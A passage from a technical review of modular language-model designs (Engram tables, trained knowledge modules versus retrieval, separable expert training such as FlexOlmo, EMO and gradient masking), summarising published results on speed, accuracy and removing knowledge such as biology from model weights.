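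*Memory Grafting* describes a variant that performed better. A finished language model converts the three million most frequent short phrases into vectors, which are stored under their exact phrases. A new model looks up these vectors and uses Engram's hashed rows for other phrases. The average score rose to 46.98 in the smaller model and 53.86 in the larger one. This suggests that better entries help, but it doesn't show that collisions were the problem, because the variant also draws on a much larger model's training. The stored vectors take up about 12 GB per layer and are not counted in the comparison of trainable parameters.

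In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two MoE models with hashed tables for sequences of two and three tokens, and both almost stopped using the tables. By the end of the first stage of training, the gates in both models were nearly closed, with average values of at most 0.0031. Deleting the larger model's table of 1.77 billion parameters changed its loss by less than 0.001.

Vollmer's gate compares the token's vector with a fixed learned vector and doesn't use the retrieved entry. This difference from DeepSeek's gate may matter, because Vollmer's gate can learn that a lookup is useful in certain contexts but can't reject an entry that doesn't fit. If many entries are noisy, the best option may be to close the gate everywhere. Vollmer suggests two other causes, collisions and early layers that already combine neighbouring tokens, but didn't test either. Still, the case shows that a model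 with an added table won't necessarily store anything useful in it.

DeepSeek evidently considers the method worthwhile. Its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, which also cover sequences of four tokens and have about 16 million rows each. The model performs better than its predecessor, but it is also considerably larger and has different attention layers and training data, so the comparison can't show what the tables add. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a related kind of lookup layer.

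### What a lookup costs

The lookup moves very little data. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, calculate that each token needs about 5 KB from each Engram module. With two modules, that is 10 KB per token, compared with the 2 GB of weights that the example MoE model, with one billion active parameters, reads to produce a token. A server that produces 70,000 tokens per second would read 0.7 GB per second from the tables, about a hundredth of what its connection to ordinary memory can carry.

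The time available for a lookup is a tighter limit than bandwidth. When a model generates text, the system can't look up a phrase until the model has chosen the phrase's last token. If the module is in layer 2, the fetch has to finish while the first layer is computing. Ma and colleagues put this time at about 56 millionths of a second for a model with 32 billion parameters on four graphics processors. A module in layer 15 leaves much more time, but the table is most useful early in the network.

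Two groups timed models with the tables in ordinary memory. Cheng, Tian and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in the second block of two dense models. Ma and colleagues, at Peking University, Alibaba Cloud and other institutions, timed Qwen models. Ma's group had no trained Engram tables, so they performed the lookups and calculations but didn't add the results to the model's vectors. Their test gives a fair idea of the speed but doesn't measure quality.

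| Model | Timed by | Tokens per second without table | With table | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4 billion | Cheng, Tian and colleagues | 9,032 | 8,858 | −1.9 |
| Dense, 8 billion | Cheng, Tian and colleagues | 6,316 | 6,140 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ma and colleagues | 6,184 | 5,684 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ma and colleagues | 4,186 | 3,910 | −6.6 |

The two groups used different processors and software, which may explain why the slowdown was larger in the second test. Ma and colleagues also tried a memory pool that several servers can share through a fast link called CXL. The shared pool was about 1 per cent slower than each server's own memory, so a group of servers might need only one copy of the table.

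Engram therefore improves quality for a given amount of computation but adds a small delay. Faster retrieval would instead mean that the model gives the same answer sooner. Engram could still save time indirectly if a small model with a table matched a larger one without it. But the evidence on quality comes from MoE models with tables of up to 18.5 billion parameters, while the evidence on speed comes from dense models with a much larger table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues don't report how that larger table affects the models' answers.

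Whether two models use the same resources also depends on what the comparison counts. A table of 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, even if the model reads only a few kilobytes of it for each token. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) found that some small puzzle-solving models owe much of their success to lookup tables more than 30 times the size of the main network. Counts of model size often leave these tables out. The 27-billion-parameter comparison avoids this problem because it counts every row of the table.

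Replacing experts with table rows might make an MoE model faster on a busy server. If 32 tokens were processed together and routed independently, the graphics processor would read about 68 experts per layer in the 72-expert model and about 54 in the 55-expert Engram model. It would read about a fifth fewer expert weights, and the time saved could outweigh the delay from the lookup. Cheng, Tian and colleagues didn't time this case because they used dense models to keep communication between experts out of the measurement.

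## Are trained knowledge modules faster than retrieving documents?

A common way to give a language model extra knowledge leaves its weights unchanged. Software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a paper claims that a trained module makes retrieval faster, RAG is usually the baseline. It has four steps:

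1. A search program turns the question into a vector and finds the passages with the most similar vectors.
2. Software pastes those passages into the prompt with the question.
3. The model reads the whole prompt.
4. The model writes the answer, one token at a time.

The time for an answer of n tokens is therefore roughly

search + reading + n × (time per token)

RAG mainly increases the first two terms. *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (Caccia, Ansell and colleagues, 2025) uses passages of 256 tokens and questions of about 40. Adding five passages lengthens the prompt from about 40 tokens to about 1,320. On Adhinarayanan and Jayasena's reference chip, a model with seven billion weights would need at least 2 milliseconds to process the short prompt and at least 8 to process the long one. The passages also enlarge the KV cache, which slightly increases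 the time per token.

Papers often report the time to the first token, which includes the time spent finding and reading documents. Suppose a system takes 500 milliseconds to produce its first token and 20 milliseconds for each later token. Cutting the first-token time to 200 milliseconds makes a 10-token answer about 80 per cent faster, but a 200-token answer only 7 per cent faster.

### A network that imitates a search

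*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older method, kNN-LM, which searches at every token, and replaces the search with a trained network. kNN-LM first runs a model through a large body of text and records, at each position, the model's internal vector and the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the recorded vectors nearest to the current one and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. For five billion tokens of text, these records take up 40 terabytes.

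Wei and colleagues train a network of feed-forward layers to predict the result of that search directly from the model's vector. The network has about one billion weights and takes up 4 GB. The system then mixes its prediction with the model's own:

p(next token) = λ p_memory + (1 − λ) p_model

In one example, the next word is a general's surname, Bradley. The model alone gives it a probability of 0.01, and the memory gives it 0.75. If λ is 0.4, the mixture gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 0.31.

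The system produced its first token 2.5 times as fast as RAG with five documents, and its throughput was 1.5 times as high. The paper's abstract reports "2.5× faster inference", but that figure applies only to the first token. The plain model, with neither the memory nor retrieval, was about 1.2 times as fast as the system. This suggests that its throughput was about 1.8 times that of RAG, making it the fastest of the three.

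The table shows how well each system answered questions, in per cent.

| Test | Llama 2: alone | RAG | Memory | Mistral: alone | RAG | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2 | 14.6 | 27.0 | 20.6 | 22.6 | 25.2 |
| WebQA | 32.1 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 37.5 |
| TriviaQA | 56.9 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 61.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 29.2 | 31.6 | 30.0 | 32.1 | 35.5 | 32.5 |
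| HotpotQA | 22.7 | 19.6 | 25.7 | 21.0 | 29.8 | 24.1 |
| Average | 32.8 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 33.4 | 36.1 |

The memory scored higher on average with both models, but RAG beat it in five of the ten comparisons. RAG did worse than the model alone in four comparisons, which suggests that these models used the retrieved passages badly. Wei and colleagues give examples in which the search found the right passage but the model still answered wrongly. They also tuned λ separately for each test, while RAG always used five documents.

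The memory's network stays the same size no matter how much text it trains on, so neither its speed nor its capacity changes. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a billion weights could hold about 250 megabytes of facts. The memory also has no sections for separate subjects, and all of it runs for every token.

A successor, *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses two trained memories and a router that sets their weights for each token. The paper reports that the first token arrives 2.9 to 3.0 times sooner than with RAG or kNN-LM. The system also has a store of written facts, because changing a fact in a trained memory means retraining or rebuilding that memory. It searches this store once per question and copies the stored answer if a reliability check accepts it. In the tests, the store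 held questions and answers from the benchmarks' own training sets, while RAG searched Wikipedia, so the accuracy comparison gave the two systems different information.

### Facts that the attention layers can read

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study, stores each fact as a pair of vectors. Other software first reduces documents to facts with a name, a property and a value, such as (Vividence, description, a customer management applications firm). An encoder turns "the description of Vividence" into a key vector and the description itself into a value vector. Small trained adapters then convert both vectors into the format that the model's attention layers use, so the words of a question can attend to stored facts as they do to earlier words.

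In KBLaM, the facts don't attend to each other, which avoids most of the computation. Microsoft's *Introducing KBLaM* equates 10,000 facts with about 200,000 tokens of text. If those tokens were in the prompt, each attention head would make about 20 billion comparisons to read them. With KBLaM, each head makes about 400,000 comparisons for a 40-token question.

With 4,096 stored facts, KBLaM produced its first token sooner than a RAG system that put only five facts into the prompt. Wang and colleagues counted RAG's search as taking no time, which favoured RAG. They compared KBLaM's answers only with those of a model that had every fact in its prompt, not with the RAG system's. Their hardware allowed at most 200 facts in that prompt. KBLaM did about as well as that model on invented facts like those in its training data, and worse on facts from the emails of the energy company Enron.

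The KBLaM paper tested the model's attention as a search tool against BM25, a standard keyword search. On the invented facts, the two put the right fact in their top five about equally often. BM25 did better on the Enron facts, and KBLaM did better when the question reworded a name.

KBLaM has two weaknesses as a store of facts. It stores each value as a fixed-length vector, so the model may fail to reproduce exact names or numbers, which are often what people want to look up. It also has to compare each token of the question with every fact, so *KARLA* describes the method as suitable only for small knowledge bases.

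### One adapter per document

The "Knowledge Modules" of Caccia and colleagues come closer to the idea of a knowledge node. Each document gets its own LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's weight matrices:

W becomes W + AB

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, an adapter of the size they use has about 131,000 weights.

To train a module, the researchers run two versions of the same model, one with part of the document in its prompt and the other with only the adapter. Training changes the adapter until the second version's predictions and internal vectors resemble the first's on summaries and questions generated from the document. The researchers also train another adapter, called an "extractor", on questions about other documents so that it learns how to use modules or retrieved passages.

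The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. NarrativeQA scores measure overlap with a reference answer. QuALITY scores are the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and random guessing would give 25%.

| Added to the model | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 27.8 |
| Module | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Retrieved passages | 28.2 | 41.0 |
| Extractor | 20.9 | 39.3 |
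| Module and extractor | 33.8 | 59.1 |
| Retrieved passages and extractor | 36.7 | 62.2 |
| All three | 40.8 | 66.3 |

Retrieved passages beat modules with and without the extractor, but the best system combined passages and modules. The extractor raised RAG's QuALITY score by 21 points. Some of that gain comes from learning the format of the test, since the extractor alone added 11.5 points. Still, RAG baselines without such training, including the one in *MLP Memory*, may understate how well RAG can perform.

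Caccia and colleagues measure efficiency in tokens. On NarrativeQA, a system with a module and eight retrieved passages scored 42.4, and one with 16 passages and no module scored 42.5. The module therefore halved the retrieved text with almost the same score. They didn't convert this into seconds, and token counts leave out the time needed to load the module. By a rough calculation from Llama's dimensions, a module has about 42 million weights, or 84 MB to load, while a 5,000-token document is about 20 KB of text.

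They also assumed that the system already knew which document each question was about. With thousands of documents, software would first have to search for the right module, adding back a search step like RAG's.

### Facts kept out of the weights

The designs described so far add knowledge to a finished model. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) try to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. A separate language model with eight billion weights marks the facts in Wikipedia articles to build a database of 54.6 million entries, one of which might link "Napoleon" and "birth date" to 15 August 1769. During pretraining, the training text includes the date after a lookup request, but the loss excludes it, so the model is trained to request the date but not to predict it.

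The model with a database has 382 million weights and scored 31.9 on FactScore, which measures the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0, and Llama 2 with seven billion weights scored 34.0. Without its database, the first model's score fell to 12.8. So almost all the facts it used for biographies were in the database, where people can read them.

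In tests of models with 355 million weights, the new model did better than RAG on biographies (a score of 23.9 against 20.1) but worse at completing short factual statements (58.7 per cent correct against 75.8). The RAG system's scores before retrieval match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, not the version that Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, so the two systems may also have had different training data.

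This comparison covers accuracy but not speed. Zhao and colleagues list the extra tokens for lookup requests as a drawback in both training and use. Any speedup would have to come from using a small model instead of a large one. That might work for biographies, but on general language tests their models only matched ordinary models of the same size.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the requests. The model produces a single marker, and the software uses the model's internal vector at that point as the query. A lookup then takes one extra step and adds the retrieved text to the prompt. On a test of short factual questions, the 360-million-weight model scores about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither of those is a recent model, and both presumably answered without retrieval.

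### Speed at equal accuracy

| Design | What improved | Compared with | Accuracy against RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Memory | Time to first token (2.5 times) and throughput (1.5 times) | RAG with five documents | Better on average, worse in half the comparisons |
| KBLaM | Time to first token | RAG with five facts and a free search | Not compared |
| Knowledge Modules | Retrieved text (halved) | RAG with an extractor | Almost equal |
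| Large Memory Language Models | Factual accuracy for a given model size | Ordinary models | Better on one test, worse on the other |

None of these comparisons shows that a module is faster at equal accuracy. MLP Memory comes closest on time and Knowledge Modules on accuracy. The papers make a good case that a module can avoid much of the searching and reading in RAG. This claim is narrower than the one about knowledge nodes, because the module saves time by keeping text out of the prompt, not by leaving most of the model's weights unused.

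### Changing and checking what the system knows

The designs also differ in how much work they need before the first question and after a fact changes.

| Design | Work in advance | To change a fact | To remove a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Index the documents | Edit the document and index it again | Delete the text |
| MLP Memory | As much computation as one pass of training for a seven-billion-weight model | Retrain or rebuild the memory | Retrain or rebuild the memory |
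| KBLaM | 24 to 48 hours on one processor | Encode that fact again | Delete its vectors |
| Knowledge Modules | 1,500 training steps per document | Retrain that document's module | Delete the module, or retrain it without the fact |
| Large Memory Language Models | Pretraining on specially marked text | Edit the entry | Delete the entry |

RAG's main advantage is that a user who doubts an answer can read the passages behind it. Corrections to the documents also take effect with the next question. MLP Memory has no passages to check. It is also tied to the internal vectors of one model, and Lu and colleagues couldn't build a version for Llama 3.1 because they didn't have enough storage for the records. KBLaM keeps some of RAG's transparency, since its attention scores show which facts the model used. Each entry in Co-LMLM's database points to a source document.

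An outside database can be better than RAG for removing knowledge. Deleting a document from a RAG system doesn't remove what the model learned about the subject in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on invented authors and deleted the database entries for 5 per cent of the material. By the benchmark's statistical test, the model then behaved like one that had never seen that material, and its other scores didn't fall.

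Training a module also takes computation. Each Knowledge Module trains on 12,000 examples for its document (1,500 steps of eight examples), and each example probably takes more computation than reading five retrieved passages. A module that replaced those passages would therefore have to answer more than 10,000 questions about its document before it saved any computation overall.

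## Can a model be trained so that its modules work on their own?

A part of a model can specialise in a subject without being separable from the rest. One expert in Qwen3 supplies most of the Java features in its layer, but the model may still need the other 127 experts there to answer a question about Java. To test whether a module is separable, researchers can keep only the module and the model's shared parts, then check whether the model still handles the subject. They can also remove the module and check whether the model loses that subject and little else. A module can pass the first test and fail the second, for instance if the rest of the model holds another copy of the knowledge.

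Ordinary training doesn't produce modules that reliably pass either test, but several groups have changed the training so that it does. Their models work, but the methods reduce general ability, take more computation or require labelled data.

### Experts trained apart

The most direct method is to train each expert on its own subject. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, did this at Meta in three steps:

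1. Branch: they made three copies of Llama 2, a dense model with seven billion weights.
2. Train: they trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia.
3. Mix: they built an MoE model whose experts were the feed-forward layers of the three copies and the original. They averaged the remaining weights, including attention, and trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens from all the subjects, so that a new router could learn to pick two experts per token.

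The table shows how the copies scored after the second step, in per cent.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Factual questions (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 14.7 | 12.8 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics copy | 39.5 | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| Code copy | 12.0 | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia copy | 11.7 | 11.0 | 57.2 |

Each specialist lost some knowledge outside its subject, and the copy trained on code lost about half its score on factual questions. The subjects also overlapped, since training on mathematics nearly doubled the score for writing programs.

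After mixing, the model averaged 47.9 across five kinds of test, compared with 40.7 for the original and 44.5 for a dense model trained further on the same data. But an MoE model whose experts all started as identical copies of the original reached 47.3 with slightly more computing time, so dividing the experts by subject added little to the score. Its main benefit was that separate groups of processors could train the copies without constantly exchanging data, which let them process about twice as much text. The mixed model also uses 11.1 billion weights per token, compared with the original's 6.7 billion.

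The router didn't always match problems to the expert in their subject either. It often sent school mathematics problems to the code expert and the general one, though it relied more on the mathematics expert for a harder set. Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not remove experts from the mixed model in their main experiments, so these results concern specialisation and give little evidence about whether the experts can work on their own.

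### Experts that an owner can withdraw

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed the model in *FlexOlmo* so that its modules could be removed. They wanted organisations to be able to help train a model on their private data without handing over the data, and to withdraw that contribution later.

Every data owner starts from the same public model of seven billion weights. The owner builds a small MoE model with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layer. The owner then freezes one expert and the attention, and trains the other expert on their own data. Because every new expert trains alongside the same frozen one, experts from different owners can be combined later. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the average score in a test with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

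The router also has to come together without joint training. For a token with vector x, it gives expert i the score

score(i) = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The vector rᵢ starts as the average of the vectors that a separate embedding model assigns to documents from owner i, and is then trained along with the expert. During training, an owner's expert competes only with the public expert, not with other owners' experts. The negative number bᵢ compensates for this by making the router require a clearer match before it prefers an owner's expert to the public one. Software merges the experts by collecting them and their vectors into one model, and withdraws an expert by deleting it and its rᵢ. Deletion removes the influence of that owner's data because no other expert has learned from it.

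The full model has one public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Its average score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. (The abstract gives an average relative gain of 41 per cent, but these two averages imply 24 per cent.) When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. This is what should happen if the module is separable, though they report the test for only one expert.

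We can use the version with four experts to estimate how much keeping the data apart lowers performance. With some extra tuning of the router on public text, it averaged 47.8. An ordinary MoE model trained on all the data together reached 51.5, but needed about twice the computation. With equal computation, and so half the data, the ordinary model reached 46.3. Keeping the data apart therefore did not lower the score for a fixed amount of computation, but it left the score almost four points below that of the model trained on all the data.

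Shi and colleagues also tested a system much closer to the simple picture of a knowledge node, in which a classifier reads the question and sends it to one specialist model. This system averaged only 40.0 or 40.8, depending on the classifier. On mathematics, the mathematics specialist scored 50.4 by itself, but the system scored 41.5 with one classifier and 21.5 with the other, because the classifiers often picked the wrong specialist. FlexOlmo avoids depending on a single specialist by running several experts for each token. Its score on the MMLU exam questions rose until four experts were active, then levelled off.

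FlexOlmo takes more computation to use because it runs several full-sized experts. In another test, a version with three experts averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a dense model trained further from the same starting point with the same budget, but it did 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token. FlexOlmo's modules can be separated, but using them makes the model slower than the dense model it was built from.

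Both methods also require someone to choose the subjects before training and sort the data by subject. Wang and colleagues, who trained the MoE model EMO, object that subject labels are often ambiguous and hard to obtain for a whole training set, and that a fixed list leaves the model poorly prepared for subjects not on it. The overlap between mathematics and code in Branch-Train-MiX supports their objection, because giving those two subjects separate nodes would impose a division that the training results don't show.

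### Letting each document pick its experts

EMO, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley, published in May 2026, relies on most documents sticking to one topic instead of using a list of subjects. A standard router can send each token to any of the experts. EMO limits all the tokens in a document to the same smaller pool of experts, which can differ between documents.

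For each token t, the router computes a list of probabilities pₜ, one per expert. The software averages these lists over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

D = the d largest entries of (1/T) Σ pₜ

The model then selects k experts for each token from the pool D. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.

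Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool has room for two, and each token uses one. A document has three tokens:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Token 3 would have gone to expert 4 in a standard model, but now only the experts in the pool are available. Their probabilities for this token, 0.1 and 0.3, become 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling, so it goes to expert 2. Over many documents, the experts that share a pool learn from the same kinds of text.

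One of two details that mattered was load balancing. Balancing over only a few documents conflicts with the shared pools and makes training unstable, so Wang and colleagues counted expert use over a much larger set of documents.

The other was the size of the pool. When they trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts, the model did best with 32 at test time. It scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts, but 29.6 with 8 and 33.6 with all 128. They fixed this by drawing the pool size at random for each document, from 8 up to all 128. The scores rose to 33.7, 37.0 and 38.1 for 8, 32 and 128 experts, so the model no longer got worse when it had more experts available.

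### Keeping a fraction of the experts

To find out how this training affects performance, Wang and colleagues trained a standard MoE model with the same design (14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, and 8 of 128 experts per token) on the same data. They trained both models on one trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. The table gives the models' scores, in per cent, with all experts available.

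| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is behind on four of the five rows, by up to 1.9 points, although Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched. The gaps are small, but EMO was also mostly behind in a shorter training run of 130 billion tokens. I read the gaps as a modest loss of general ability.

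They then cut both models down for each subject, such as physics or law. They ran example questions set aside for that subject, usually several hundred, through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and deleted all but the top ones. With a quarter of its experts left, EMO lost about 1 point, and with an eighth, about 3. The standard model lost about 10 and 15. The next table shows EMO's scores in more detail, with no further training after the cut.

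| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

Guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, so the full model is only about 18 points better than chance. With 16 experts, EMO loses 3 of those points, about a sixth of its lead over guessing. A 15-point loss would leave the standard model at about 27 per cent, close to chance.

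The written answers differ just as clearly. When Wang and colleagues asked how much longer Harry slept than James, the standard model with eight experts produced a long string of repeated numbers. EMO with eight experts worked through the problem and answered correctly. EMO made mistakes on other questions, but its sentences were still readable.

The researchers also tested whether the standard model had failed because they kept the wrong experts. They chose experts with Easy-EP, a more elaborate method that other researchers developed for shrinking MoE models. It helped the standard model when many experts remained, but the score still fell steeply as they removed more. EMO did about equally well with either method. In a separate test, a single example prompt containing a few solved questions was enough to choose its experts. Choosing experts at random quickly brought the scores down to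 chance. The difference between the models therefore seems to come from training, not from how the experts were chosen.

Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts that processed them. EMO's groups included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, while the standard model's groups were word classes. In EMO, the tokens of one document usually fell into the same group. The division was clearer in later layers than in early ones.

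EMO works with only some of its experts, but nobody has tested whether switching off experts removes the knowledge they hold. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for gambling or for risky biomedical knowledge, but the shared expert, the attention layers or experts from other pools could still hold much of that knowledge. The subsets also suit only questions that have a subject. MMLU has an "other" category for questions that fit nowhere else, which the researchers left out of their averages. EMO's subsets did worse in that category than models of the same size trained from scratch, though they did as well or better on average over the named subjects.

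### What the smaller model saves

Removing experts from EMO saves memory. A version with 32 experts per layer would need roughly 7 GB instead of 28. The amount of computation per token stays the same because eight experts still process each token. Wang and colleagues report no latency or throughput measurements, so there is no evidence yet that the smaller version runs faster.

A version of the model with only 32 experts might run faster in some settings. For one user with enough fast memory, there should be little difference, because the chip reads eight experts per layer either way. On a server that handles 32 questions about the same subject together, a standard model reads about 112 of its 128 experts at each step if experts are chosen independently for each token, while the smaller version reads at most 32. A device that would otherwise fetch experts from disk could also run much faster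 if the smaller version fits in memory. These are estimates based on how the hardware works, and someone would have to time the models to confirm them.

ModuleFormer (2023), an earlier attempt at a model of this kind, trained its router so that the choice of expert depended more strongly on the token. Its developers compared it only with dense models. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it and found that it did no better than a standard MoE model and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40 per cent of its experts. They consider this consistent with the original results. They give no figures, and ModuleFormer competes with their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

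Developers may not have to train a modular model from scratch. Wang and colleagues took the standard model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion using document pools. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8 on MMLU, against 41.4 for EMO and about 32 for the standard model. Using document pools for less than 5 per cent of the training therefore gave a large part of the benefit. In another preliminary test, they trained a set of 32 experts further on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the set had improved alone.

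### Choosing which weights may learn

EMO's training encourages related documents to use the same experts, but it doesn't prevent knowledge of biology from being stored in other parts of the model too. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, directly controls where knowledge is stored by limiting which weights each text can update.

In the forum proposal by rrenaud, a component that doesn't match the label of an example stays switched off. Gradient routing leaves every component running and blocks only the learning. For a layer's output a, the software passes on

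m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but transmits no gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction is the same whatever m is. But only the first term transmits a gradient, so if m is 0, the example can't change the weights behind that output by this path.

Keeping the whole model active during training helps when labels are incomplete. Suppose a developer wants all knowledge of forests in one region of a model but has labelled only half of the stories about forests. The labelled stories train the region to predict words such as "tree". Because the region is also active on unlabelled forest stories and already predicts those words well, there is less error to train other weights to predict them. Cloud and colleagues call this "absorption".

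They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some forest stories lacked labels, deleting the region removed more knowledge of forests than training a new model without the labelled stories did. They compared this with a version of DEMix in which one expert runs only on labelled forest stories and a second runs on everything else. That version worked only when every forest story was labelled. Otherwise, the second expert learned about forests from the unlabelled stories, and deleting the forest expert achieved nothing. rrenaud's proposal would have the same weakness, because it also switches components on and off by label.

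Absorption can also bring more into the region than its label describes. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to tie the word "California" to one number in the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that number afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This helps someone who wants to use a few examples to remove a broad topic, but it makes a module's contents hard to predict.

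The rest of the model also has to work without the region. In their largest language model, with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues assigned 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on texts about dangerous biology by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. A little further training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. Even after the model was also retrained on two of the biology texts, its loss on that subject was 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The method had concentrated much of the virology in the chosen neurons, but the model needed the further training to work well without them.

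### Training the rest to manage alone

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a variant called selective gradient masking, which they developed in an Anthropic fellowship programme. They reserve some neurons and attention heads in every block for a subject, such as biology, and sort the training text into three groups.

| Text | Do the biology weights run? | Which weights learn? |
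|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Yes | Only the biology weights |
| No reliable label | Yes | All weights |
| Labelled as other subjects | No | Only the other weights |

The last row matters most for separability. While training on this text, the developer sets the biology weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer can set those weights to zero permanently.

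Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

Their model was worse at predicting biology than either of these, as intended. The labels cover whole articles, so a model trained without the biology articles still learns some biology from other articles, such as those about medicine. Selective gradient masking prevented some of this learning and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the stricter filter did.

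Training the model this way slightly raised its loss on general text. The researchers estimate that an ordinary model would reach the same general loss with about 5 per cent less computation (their introduction says 6 per cent). Both filtered models did better on general text than the ordinary model, because they used the computation saved on biology to learn other subjects.

A model can also appear to have lost knowledge that it still has, and a little retraining then brings it back. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. Their model with the biology weights deleted needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, while the model that lacked only the biology articles needed 85 million. An ordinary model whose knowledge of biology they had suppressed after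 training, with a method called RMU, needed only 13 million. By this measure, deleting the weights removes knowledge of biology almost as thoroughly as never training on it.

### Missing labels

Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method works when some labels are wrong, using data for which they knew the correct labels. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to a separate set of weights. They withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories, so training on those stories could change every weight in the model.

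In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the Spanish weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio "leakage":

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

If a developer discards the labelled stories, the leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns everything it can from the unlabelled ones that remain. In the largest model, leakage stayed below 0.02 even when 40 per cent of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters, so the method seems to work better in larger models, at least in this range.

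The gradients support the absorption explanation. When the researchers ran Spanish stories through the trained model without masking, the relative changes were much larger in the Spanish weights than in the others.

Spanish and English share few words, so they are probably easier to keep apart than biology and chemistry. Both models were tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, because models this small can't give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. Even after the knowledge is removed from the weights, a user can still supply it in a prompt.

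A more basic limit on this evidence for knowledge nodes is that the model has only one reserved region, which holds the biology weights, and no separate history module. The experiments therefore show that the model works without the biology weights, but not that the biology weights work without a history module. Leaving out the reserved region would also hardly change the speed, because it makes up less than 2 per cent of the neurons.

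### Several modules in a larger model

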